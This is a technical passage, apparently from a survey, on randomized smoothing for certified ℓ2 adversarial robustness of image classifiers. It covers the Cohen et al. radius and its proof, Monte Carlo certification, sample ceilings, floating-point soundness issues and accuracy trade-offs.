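Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which has an adjustable parameter α greater than 1. Their argument has three parts:

- For two Gaussian clouds whose centres differ by δ, the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
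- Passing both clouds through f cannot increase the divergence, so the two distributions of predicted classes differ by at most that amount.
- Changing which class is most probable requires a divergence of at least −log(1 − pA − pB + 2m), where m = (½(pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

If the perturbation creates less divergence than a change of class requires, the prediction stays the same. With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and α = 1.5, a change requires a divergence of at least 0.80. A perturbation of length r creates at most 0.75(r/σ)², so no perturbation shorter than 1.03σ can change the prediction. The program tries different values of α and keeps the largest radius.

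Anyone implementing this bound should take the formula from Li and colleagues, because Cohen and colleagues misprint the outer exponent in their appendix as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α).

### The tight radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the prediction of g stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA and pB are the smoothed probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes at x. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is at most t. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that such a number is below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

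With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, so the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The table compares this radius with the two-class radii from the other arguments.

| Guarantee | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.06σ | 0.39σ | 0.55σ |
| Slope limit of 0.80/σ | 0.13σ | 0.50σ | 0.61σ |
| Slope limit of 0.40/σ | 0.25σ | 1.00σ | 1.23σ |
| Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues) | 0.20σ | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |
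| Tight radius (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.25σ | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |

When the vote is close, the radius derived from the slope limit of 0.40/σ is almost the same as the tight radius, but the difference grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The tight radius has no upper limit as pA approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach any point in the input space, so a vote can be unanimous only if f returns the same class almost everywhere.

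With more than two classes, knowing pB separately can give a larger radius. If pA = 0.7 and the other votes are divided so that pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.90σ. Treating all the remaining votes as if they went to one rival gives 0.52σ, which is still valid. The formula can also certify a prediction with less than half the vote. For example, the radius is 0.29σ when pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2.

The theorem also holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB. This matters because these probabilities cannot be computed exactly for a neural network and have to be estimated by sampling.

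### Proof for two classes

Suppose f returns class A for a fraction pA of the noisy copies of x, with pA above 1/2, and an attacker then adds a perturbation δ. The prediction of g stays the same if f still returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so it considers the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A least often around x + δ among all those that return A with probability pA around x.

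1. **Compare the two noise clouds at each point.** Let μ(z) be the density at z of the cloud centred on x, and ν(z) the density of the cloud centred on x + δ. The worst classifier has to return A on a region with probability pA under μ, and it should have as little probability as possible under ν. It should therefore use the points where the ratio ν(z)/μ(z) is smallest.

2. **Find where the ratio is smallest.** Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

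   ν(z)/μ(z) = exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²))

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio increases in that direction, so the points with the smallest ratios form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

3. **Place the boundary.** In the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability pA around x, its boundary must be a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x in that direction.

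4. **Check that no other classifier is worse.** Take any other classifier that returns A with probability at least pA around x. Compared with the half-space, its A region gains some points outside the boundary and loses some inside. Under μ, the gain is at least as large as the loss. If t is the density ratio at the boundary, the gained points all have ratios above t and the lost points have ratios of at most t. Under ν, the gain is therefore also at least as large as the loss, so this classifier returns A around x + δ at least as often as the half-space does.

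5. **Move the cloud.** The perturbation brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the half-space's probability around x + δ is

   Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

6. **Find when the vote is tied.** This probability is above 1/2 exactly when Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is positive, which means ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

For example, if σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the worst classifier's boundary is 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of length 0.4, the boundary is 0.24 from the centre of the cloud, but A still gets at least 68% of the vote. The vote can be tied only when the perturbation reaches a length of 0.64.

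Steps 1 and 4 are a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that best detects the second distribution chooses it whenever the ratio of its density to the first's exceeds a threshold. In the smoothing proof, the two distributions are those of the noisy inputs before and after the attack, and the worst base classifier is the one whose output best distinguishes them.

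With more than two classes, the worst classifier has two parallel boundaries. It returns A on the side facing away from the perturbation, the runner-up B on the side the perturbation points towards, and other classes in between. After the perturbation, A has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and B has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R, which gives the general formula.

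### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius cannot be improved without more information about f. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier, such as the worst classifier from the proof, has the same pA and pB at x but changes g's prediction. Two base classifiers with the same vote shares can therefore have different true radii, and a certificate based only on those shares has to be valid for both. The ball of radius R is thus the largest region that can be certified from this information.

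For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4) and a score of 2, that distance is 0.4. With σ = 0.5, the probability pA is Φ(0.4/0.5) = 0.79, and the formula returns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any other noise level changes pA but gives the same radius. Smoothing leaves the predictions of a linear classifier unchanged, because a Gaussian centred on the input always has more than half its probability on the input's side of the flat boundary.

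The same calculation works for the steep one-input score in the previous section, whose sign changes at x = 0.1. Its maximum slope of 100 gave a Lipschitz certificate of only 0.01 at x = 0. Smoothing uses only the predicted class, not the score, so the steepness does not affect the certified radius. With σ = 0.1, pA is 0.84 and the certified radius is 0.1, the full distance to the boundary.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true radius. One example is the earlier classifier that returns B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A elsewhere, with σ = 1. At x = 0, A gets 55% of the vote, so the certified radius is 0.12. But B's share of the vote is largest at x = 0, where the noise is centred on the interval. A therefore wins the vote at every input, and the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a classifier of this form to prove that the certified radius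 can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the prediction of g never changes.

Knowing more about f can enlarge the certified radius. In the slope calculation, the worst-case function jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that a function with a limited slope cannot jump this way, so its smoothed version has a tighter bound on its slope. This tighter bound requires averaging continuous scores rather than whole votes, which jump between 0 and 1.

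This approach can give only a moderate gain when the slope limit applies to the whole input space. Delattre and colleagues calculate that the gain is greatest when the base function's slope limit equals the limit from smoothing. The combined limit is then 21% lower than either one alone, and the radius is about 26% larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead uses the slope near each input, and argues that ignoring this local slope partly explains why certificates are smaller than the robustness observed in practice. However, the guarantee then depends on a reliable limit for the network's slope, which ordinary smoothing does not need.

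### The certificate as a Lipschitz property

The tight radius can also be derived from a slope limit, provided the limit takes account of how one-sided the vote is. A smoothed probability can have its maximum slope of 0.40/σ only when it equals 1/2. For H to be 0.9, h must average 0.9 over the noise cloud. The steepest such H comes from a half-space whose boundary is 1.28σ from x, where the noise is less dense. In general, Salman and colleagues show that a smoothed probability p has a slope of at most

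exp(−½Φ⁻¹(p)²) / (σ√(2π))

The slope is at most 0.18/σ when p = 0.9 and 0.027/σ when p = 0.99. The simple slope limit uses 0.40/σ for every probability between 1/2 and pA, so it underestimates the radius when pA is close to 1.

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed probability removes this dependence on p. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(H(x)) is the slope of H divided by the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). That density is exp(−½Φ⁻¹(p)²)/√(2π), so dividing the bound on the slope of H by it leaves 1/σ. Φ⁻¹(H(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any function h with values between 0 and 1.

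*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves the same property with the Neyman–Pearson argument. Both proofs appeared soon after Cohen and colleagues first circulated their theorem. They are more general than that theorem because h can be a continuous score as well as a vote. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), for example, applies the property to a score computed from a network's internal features.

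A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The gap between them, initially Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so it cannot close until ‖δ‖ reaches R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, like the certificate for Lipschitz-bounded networks. The divisor is 2L instead of √2·L because the constant applies to each class separately, so one class's value can fall by the full amount L allows while another's rises by the same amount. With smoothing, L is 1/σ for every base classifier.

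The property also limits how much a class's share of the vote can change. For a class with share p and a perturbation of length r, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the limits as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ). If a class has 90% of the vote and r = 0.5σ, its share after the perturbation must be between 78% and 96%.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate at x guarantees that g returns the same class for x + δ whenever the ℓ2 length of δ is less than R. It assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture, activation functions, slope or training. As *RRISE* (2026) emphasises, it covers any perturbation within the radius, whatever its source. Even an attacker who knows every weight in the network and has unlimited computing power cannot change g's prediction with a perturbation shorter than R.

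The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. If a developer certifies g but runs the base classifier f on single, noise-free images to save time, the certificate does not apply, and f may be as easy to fool as before. The certificate also applies only at the noise level for which it was computed. In practice, g is estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee for a working system holds only with a stated high probability.

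Each certificate applies to one input, so a radius of 1 at one photograph implies nothing about the radius at an unrelated one, and some inputs may have a radius close to zero. A deployed system may receive an image x′ that an attacker has already altered. Certifying x′ is still useful because, if its radius is larger than the attacker's perturbation, the original image lies within that radius and g would have returned the same class for it.

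As with any certificate, the guaranteed class may be wrong. A base classifier that always returns "cat" has pA = 1 and an infinite radius for every image. High certified accuracy therefore requires a base classifier that classifies noisy images correctly, which becomes harder as σ increases.

The certificate does not cover perturbations longer than R, which may or may not change the prediction. The interval example shows that g can be stable far beyond R, so a small radius is not evidence that an adversarial example exists nearby.

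Many changes that look minor to a person have a large ℓ2 length. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16. Brightening every component of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation of length 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, more than three times that radius. Rotating the image slightly or shifting it by one pixel can change many components by much more. A root-mean-square change of 0.1 gives a length of about 39. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks do not fit a limit on the perturbation's norm, and they exclude those attacks from their guarantee. The classifier may still handle a rotated image correctly, but the certificate cannot prove it unless the rotated image lies within R of the original.

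## Estimating the certificate by sampling and its computing cost

The certified radius depends on pA, the leading class's share of the vote, which is an average over every possible noise vector. Computing this average exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a random sample of noisy copies of the input. An unlucky sample can make pA look larger than it is, so every certificate has a failure probability α, which they set to 0.001.

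The algorithm PREDICT returns the class that the smoothed classifier g predicts, and a second algorithm, CERTIFY, returns a class and a radius. Either can abstain, meaning it gives no answer.

### Predicting a class

PREDICT has four steps:

1. Add n independent noise vectors to the input and classify the n noisy copies with f.
2. Count the votes for each class and take the two largest counts.
3. Calculate how probable a split at least this uneven would be if the two classes were equally likely to receive each vote.
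4. Return the leading class if this probability is at most α, and abstain otherwise.

The probability that PREDICT returns a class other than g's is at most α. For example, suppose n = 100 and only two classes receive votes. If both classes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would have a probability of 0.057, so PREDICT abstains. It returns a class once the split reaches 67 to 33. With more samples, a narrower lead is enough, about 55% of 1,000 votes or 52% of 10,000.

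Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25:

| Noisy copies | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% |

A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. Using only 100 copies cost just four points of accuracy, because most of the abstentions were on images that g misclassified anyway. (One sentence in the paper's appendix gives the abstention rate for 10,000 copies as 4%, but the table beside it and the main text give 1%.)

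An attacker can make abstention far more common by using a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which cannot change g's prediction but can bring the vote close to a tie. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and a perturbation of length 0.6 can lower the leading class's share to 53%. PREDICT would then abstain almost always with 100 copies, about nine times in ten with 1,000, and almost never with 10,000.

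The certificate therefore rules out a wrong answer, but the classifier may still give no answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear lead. In this example, the leading class's share is at least 60% for perturbations of length up to 0.51.

### Certifying a radius

CERTIFY also has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (100 in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues) and select the class with the most votes.
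2. Classify a new and much larger set of n copies (100,000 in the experiments) and count the votes for the selected class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on that class's true share that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The bound is the share p at which the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes is α. Any smaller share would make a count that high even less likely.

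Suppose the selected class gets 90% of the votes. If its true share were known to be 0.9, the radius would be 1.28σ. With 100 samples, the lower bound on that share is 0.775 and the radius is 0.76σ. With 100,000 samples, the bound rises to 0.897 and the radius to 1.26σ.

The first two steps need separate samples because the bound is valid only for a class selected before the votes are counted. If both steps used the same votes, CERTIFY would tend to select a class whose share in that sample was above its true share, and the lower bound would exceed the true share too often. Selecting the wrong class in the first step does little harm, because a class other than g's prediction has a true share of at most 1/2. CERTIFY then abstains unless the lower bound exceeds that true share, which has a probability of at most α.

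The radius formula also requires an upper bound on the runner-up class's share, for which CERTIFY uses one minus the lower bound on pA. Cohen and colleagues found that most noisy samples not assigned to the leading class are typically assigned to a single other class, so using this bound reduces the certified radius only slightly.

The failure probability applies to each image separately, so certifying 1,000 images with α = 0.001 produces at most one false certificate on average. Certified accuracy measured this way is therefore approximate, but Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns it into a lower bound on the true value. If CERTIFY gives a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, the lower bound is 48.0% with 99.9% confidence.

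### The sample ceiling

Even if f returns the same class everywhere, so that the true radius is infinite, a finite sample can certify only a limited radius. When a class has a true share of p, the probability that all n votes go to it is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound for a unanimous vote is the p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

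For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the largest certifiable radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, which Cohen and colleagues round to 10⁵, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million. Changing α has much less effect. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

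Because of this ceiling, certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero at some radius for each noise level. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, that radius is 1.9. A summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2 for σ = 0.5, but this must be a misprint, since their detailed results give 19% for σ = 1.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a consumer graphics card to certify images with 100,000 noisy copies each, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. They certified 500 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Certifying all of them at that speed would have taken about 64 days.

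### Stopping early

Many applications need to know only whether a prediction is stable within a chosen radius r. It is if pA is above Φ(r/σ), which is 69% for r = 0.5σ and 97.7% for r = 2σ. A few dozen votes can often be enough to decide this. However, CERTIFY cannot stop as soon as the answer looks clear, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Checking repeatedly would raise the probability of a false certificate.

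Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a new interval for pA as votes arrive. The probability that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most α, so the program can stop sampling at any time.

One way to build such a sequence is to recalculate the Clopper–Pearson bounds only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The check at 2ᵏ votes gets a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to α.

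The other way uses an imaginary betting game for each possible value p of the share. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote, dividing the stake according to the votes so far. If p is the true share, the odds are fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method therefore rules out every p for which the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 units when α = 0.001. If all votes go to the selected class, 25 votes are enough to certify r = 0.5σ, and about 460 to certify r = 2σ.

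Voráček compared both constructions with an earlier method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries samples of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies in turn. The table gives the average number of copies each method needed to reach a decision on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Checks at powers of two | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
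| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

These methods reduce computation and keep the guarantee for each input. However, the user learns only whether an input is certified at one preset radius, and inputs with pA close to the threshold still need many copies. Measuring pA itself also still takes many copies. Narrowing it to an interval 0.01 wide took about 200,000 on average, twice the usual number.

Voráček also improved the bound for a fixed sample size. When the true share is above α^(1/n), the Clopper–Pearson bound can never exceed the true share, so it is more cautious than α requires. Including a random number in the calculation makes the failure probability exactly α. The gain is usually small. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the median random number raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

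A base classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can also reduce the number of copies needed, because its scores vary less under noise.

### Replacing the noisy copies with an approximation

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid running the network on noisy copies at all. Their method, LBS, works as follows:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute the Jacobian of its last hidden layer with respect to the image.
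2. Treat that layer as a linear function of the noise, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the logits.
3. Convert this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. This conversion is the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 sets of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest one, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula to that count.

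Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network. On a data-centre graphics card, the time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one network.

Lin and colleagues' argument does not establish their claim that LBS preserves the formal guarantee. The linear approximation in the second step assumes that the noise is small, but with σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, while the image has a length of at most about 55. Their theorem covers only the third step, and it bounds the error there only when the logits vary little under noise. The bound also contains a constant that the method never calculates.

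The Clopper–Pearson bound in the fourth step accounts for random variation in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the votes f would actually produce. The radius calculation does not subtract this error.

The LBS results suggest that the error can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise and smoothed with σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified the correct class at radius 0 for 8.4% of test images, while the reported figure for LBS was 85.4%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 0.8% and 81.1%.

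Lin and colleagues present this as stronger certified robustness. But both methods are supposed to calculate a lower bound on the same quantity, pA, which sampling 100,000 copies measures accurately. For about 77% of the images, LBS must have calculated a majority for the correct class that f's votes did not support. LBS is therefore a fast estimate based on an approximate model, and its radii are not certificates for the smoothed classifier.

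### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a certificate that needs less computation and acknowledges that its guarantee is weaker. It replaces the full certificate with a proxy, a simple test that adds noise to the input once, runs the network once, and accepts the prediction if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the program runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an image that the full certificate rejected. This guarantees that, at most 5% of the time on average over future inputs, the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed.

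The 5% limit on false approvals must also hold for perturbed inputs, so the limit on clean images has to be stricter. Smoothing limits how much a perturbation of length r can raise the proxy's approval rate, so the false-approval rate on clean images must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. A calibration set of 500 images cannot establish a rate below 1/501, or about 0.2%, so this version of the proxy cannot approve anything at a radius of 0.75. A calibration that uses more computation, with 20,000 noisy copies per image, makes that radius reachable.

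The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each method certified with a ResNet-50, whether or not the predicted class was correct.

| Radius | Full certificate | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% |

The full certificate took 2,000 passes through the network per image. The proxy took 51, which is 39 times fewer, and 50 of those were to determine the predicted class. The program can also run the proxy first and the full certificate only when the proxy rejects an input. At a radius of 0.14, this certified 72.4% of images with an average of 829 passes per image. The full certificate alone certified 70.1%, a lower share because it rejects some images that the proxy approves.

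The saving from this combined method looks small compared with that from Voráček's method, which needed an average of 531 copies in one CIFAR-10 test and kept the guarantee for each input. However, the two figures are not directly comparable because the datasets, networks and radii differ.

A rate that averages 5% can be much higher for particular classes or inputs, and it can also exceed 5% overall if the calibration set is unlucky. The guarantee assumes that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could submit mostly those that the proxy wrongly approves. The paper recommends the method for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

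### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this difference can produce false certificates.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of 0.00123 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.82523, which the computer rounds to 0.825. Adding the same noise to a pixel value of 0 gives 0.00123, which needs no rounding. The digits of a noisy value can therefore reveal which pixel value it came from.

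Voráček and Hein's example uses a one-pixel classifier that subtracts a = 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input exactly. With σ = 0.5, it returns class 1 for almost all noisy copies of a. CERTIFY's method gives a radius of 1.9 around a, and a simpler, more cautious bound gives 1.26. But the classifier returns class 1 for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so g returns the other class at 0, which is 0.82 from a and therefore within both radii.

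The problem is worse for whole images. The smoothing proof relies on two nearby images producing nearly the same noisy copies. With rounding, each component might have a 99% chance of being consistent with both images, but 1,536 components would all be consistent with both only about 2 times in 10 million. A classifier designed to use this can recognise which image the noise was added to.

Voráček and Hein proved that such a classifier exists for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies all of its predictions on 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could combine a classifier of this kind with an ordinary network to fake certificates on a known test set.

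Their repair rounds each noisy image to whole pixel steps before classification. The program uses random integers to draw the rounded noisy values directly, with probabilities calculated in advance to high precision, so it never adds floating-point noise to the image. The rounding becomes part of the base classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies again. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches the adversarial input at 0.82.

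The repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tested, so there is no sign that standard training produces networks that exploit rounding. With the repair, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 if the program drew the noise once and reused it for every image. It took 31.7 seconds if the program drew new noise for each image.

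Reusing noise keeps each certificate's failure probability at α, but the failures are no longer independent, and Cohen and colleagues' correction for certified accuracy assumes independence. Reusing noise also suits offline tests better than deployed systems, where an attacker who learned the noise could look for inputs on which it gives a misleading vote.

Rounding also affects the calculation of the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked classifiers that were not designed to exploit rounding. They moved each input towards the decision boundary by the certified radius, then searched many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changed the prediction without exceeding the computed radius. On MNIST, the attack succeeded against up to 21.1% of randomised smoothing certificates with α = 0.1%, far more than sampling error alone allows.

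Many of these violations are tiny. In one example with a linear classifier, the error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius still doesn't make the certificate sound, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which this error was large enough that an attack succeeded even after they had reduced the radius by 0.1.

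They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper limits, rounds the limits outwards after every operation, and reports the lower limit of the radius. For random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. In randomised smoothing, interval arithmetic could protect the calculation of σΦ⁻¹(pA), but sampling the noisy copies would still require Voráček and Hein's integer method.

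## What smoothing costs in clean accuracy

Smoothing lowers accuracy and increases computing time. As the noise level σ rises, the largest certifiable radius grows, but the smoothed classifier g labels fewer unperturbed images correctly. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with a separate ResNet-50 for each σ, trained on images with that level of noise. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii.

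| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

No noise level is best at every radius. The σ = 0.25 network leads at a radius of 0.5, the σ = 0.5 network at 1.0 and 1.5, and the σ = 1.0 network from 2.0 onwards. Reaching a radius of 3.0 costs 23 points of clean accuracy compared with σ = 0.25. The results for CIFAR-10 cross in the same way, but at smaller radii:

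| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The curves cross because raising σ increases the multiplier in the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) but usually lowers pA. An image with pA = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.58. Doubling σ enlarges this radius only if pA stays above 0.88. If the correct class has only a narrow lead, the extra noise may cause the smoothed classifier to misclassify the image.

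The sample ceiling also affects these comparisons. On ImageNet, the σ = 0.5 network is still ahead of the σ = 1.0 network at a radius of 1.5, and its certified accuracy falls to zero at 2.0 only because its ceiling is 1.9. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the σ = 0.25 network falls behind at a radius of 0.5, well below its ceiling of 0.95.

Many of the images that count as errors in these tables are abstentions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) separated the two for CIFAR-10:

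| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% |

Between the lowest and highest noise levels, abstentions account for 25 of the 34 points of lost accuracy. With more noise, the votes spread over more classes, so CERTIFY more often finds no majority and abstains. Estimating the runner-up's share separately would avoid some abstentions, but it would not recover all 25 points because the leading class is sometimes wrong.

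The loss in clean accuracy has two deeper causes. Noise hides the features that distinguish the classes, and the majority vote moves the decision boundary.

### Noise hides the class

Suppose two images from different classes are an ℓ2 distance D apart, and we pick one at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible classifier identifies which image we picked with probability Φ(D/(2σ)). For D = 1, this is 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0.

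With only two images, g would still classify both correctly, because the correct class keeps its majority. But a real image has many neighbours from other classes. As σ rises, a noisy copy could plausibly have come from more of them, and the correct class can lose the vote.

Higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so Cohen and colleagues show that an image with twice the resolution can take twice the noise without changing the votes. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks reduces a 224 × 224 image to the size of a CIFAR-10 image and cuts noise of σ = 1.0 to 0.14. This helps explain how a network can classify 44% of ImageNet images correctly under noise as large as the whole range of pixel values.

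Adding noise to an image removes information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but a base classifier trained without noise loses far more than that. The noise vectors have such large norms that noisy images barely overlap with natural ones, and nothing in training on natural images alone pushes a network to classify the noisy ones correctly.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, applied randomised smoothing to networks trained without noise and measured their accuracy on each class. The table gives the accuracy for the worst, median and best class.

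| σ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 78%, 91%, 96% | 14%, 78%, 100% |
| 0.12 | 0%, 15%, 100% | 0%, 52%, 96% |
| 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 72% | 0%, 10%, 82% |
| 0.50 | 0%, 0%, 98% | 0%, 0%, 56% |

At σ = 0.5, the network's accuracy is zero on at least eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 98% on one. The network seems to assign most noisy images to the same one or two classes.

Training on noisy images prevents this collapse. At σ = 0.12, it raises accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class from 0% to 67%. Cohen and colleagues found that the training noise should match the smoothing noise, and that training with too little noise seems to be worse than training with too much. But matching the two does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and radius, and neither does fixing the training noise. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) kept the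 training noise at 0.5, varied only the smoothing noise, and still found this trade-off.

### Voting moves the decision boundary

Smoothing leaves a flat boundary in place but moves a curved one. If a class occupies a rounded region, more than half of the noisy copies of a point on the region's edge fall outside the region, so the class loses the vote there and its region shrinks.

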